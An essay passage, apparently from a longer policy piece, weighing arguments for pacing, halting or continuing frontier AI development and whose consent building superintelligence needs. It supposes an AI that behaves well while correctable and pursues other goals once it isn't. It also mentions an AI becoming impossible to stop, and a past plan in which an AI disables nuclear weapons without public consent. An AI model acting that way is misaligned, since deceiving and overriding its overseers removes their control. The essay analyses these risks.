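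In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the planners point out that the US president can already take control of AI companies in an emergency or block their exports, and argue that making research public would spread power more widely. They also claim that their plan allows more trial and error, because people would have ten extra years to experiment. The first reply is only partly convincing, since a government that already has some dangerous powers can still misuse new ones. On trial and error, the two sides disagree mainly about how bad the first serious error would be. Krier's approach works if people survive that error and learn from it.

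### Arguments for pacing, halting and continuing

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September 2026. He believes that recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry, and he wants to keep building while controlling the speed. He proposes letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A letter from employees also argued for pacing the work.

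The best argument for pacing is that researchers learn about dangerous systems largely by studying slightly weaker ones. A slower pace gives them time to find problems in one model before the next arrives, without giving up the benefits of AI. But the committed step provides only evaluators. METR's investigators, for example, could examine Anthropic but had no power to stop its research. Pacing becomes a hold point only if companies also agree on what the evaluators must find before training can continue.

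Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train modern AI instead of designing it, so they cannot choose its goals exactly. A system might behave well while people can correct it and pursue other goals once they can't. If it were much more intelligent than people, the first serious failure could kill everyone, leaving no chance to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban with strict control of chips, and suggest making it illegal to have even nine of the best chips from 2024 without monitoring.

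Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people who used AIs to study alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and people would be reluctant to accept that after so much work. He still thinks the plan has a chance, since it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down. But a halt must last until somebody finds a safe method, and nobody knows whether that would take ten years or a hundred.

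In late September 2026, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to stifle AI. But that month he also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg, more mildly, suggested that the whole industry does not need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

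There are serious arguments for continuing to develop AI. With every year of delay, people die whom new medicines might have saved, and a country that slows down alone may lose its influence over how others use AI. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that customers want AI they can control, so companies have a reason to improve safety as they improve capability. He also questions whether a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone much about making the models of 2026 safe.

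That is a good argument against stopping too early, but a weaker one against Plan A, which lets AI reach the level of top human experts before the long hold. Also, customers will pay for safety mainly when they can see that it is missing and are harmed themselves. A hidden fault that harms everyone in ten years would not affect this year's sales, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its tests missed faults that appeared only in use.

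Buterin suggests that people who disagree about the danger could agree now on triggers that would make them much more open to a pause, such as a catastrophic pandemic, unemployment above 25% or an attack with autonomous weapons. Those who expect none of these would give up little by agreeing. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would keep it, since companies have ignored earlier red lines. The triggers might also come too late, because a dangerous AI could become impossible to stop before it set off any of them.

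### Whose consent a plan needs

Under Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, the public would have learned about Elisson only after it had disabled the world's nuclear weapons. Few people would now defend that openly, but a company that trains a greater-than-human AI with approval only from its own managers would be doing something similar. Everyone would bear the risk, including people in countries with no AI industry and children too young to vote.

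Stopping also affects people who have not agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a treatment. No option has everyone's consent, so unanimity cannot be the requirement. But a government can lift a pause after a year, while creating a superintelligence may be impossible to undo. This is a reason to demand much broader agreement for creating one than for waiting, even though the deaths a delay causes are just as irreversible.

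The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. In the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% wanted developers to wait until they had proved superhuman AI safe and controllable, or never to build it. The survey covers only one country, and the institute, which paid for it, campaigns for a ban, but the result suggests that companies cannot assume public support.

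Plan A gives more people a say than most plans do, but mainly over the early steps. The American and Chinese governments negotiate the deal, and American voters influence it through the 2028 election. Most other countries can only observe. The planners hope to win support with a "citizen's dividend", which in their story rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Anyone receiving that much would find it hard to vote against the next step. If voters depend on the program for their income, their approval is weaker evidence that they think it is safe.

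A planner can define public support more precisely by specifying who decides and when. A national legislature could vote on the published safety case before a company trains a system expected to exceed human intelligence, and a treaty could require the same vote in several countries. The vote would have to come before training, because afterward the company would be seeking permission for a system it had already built.
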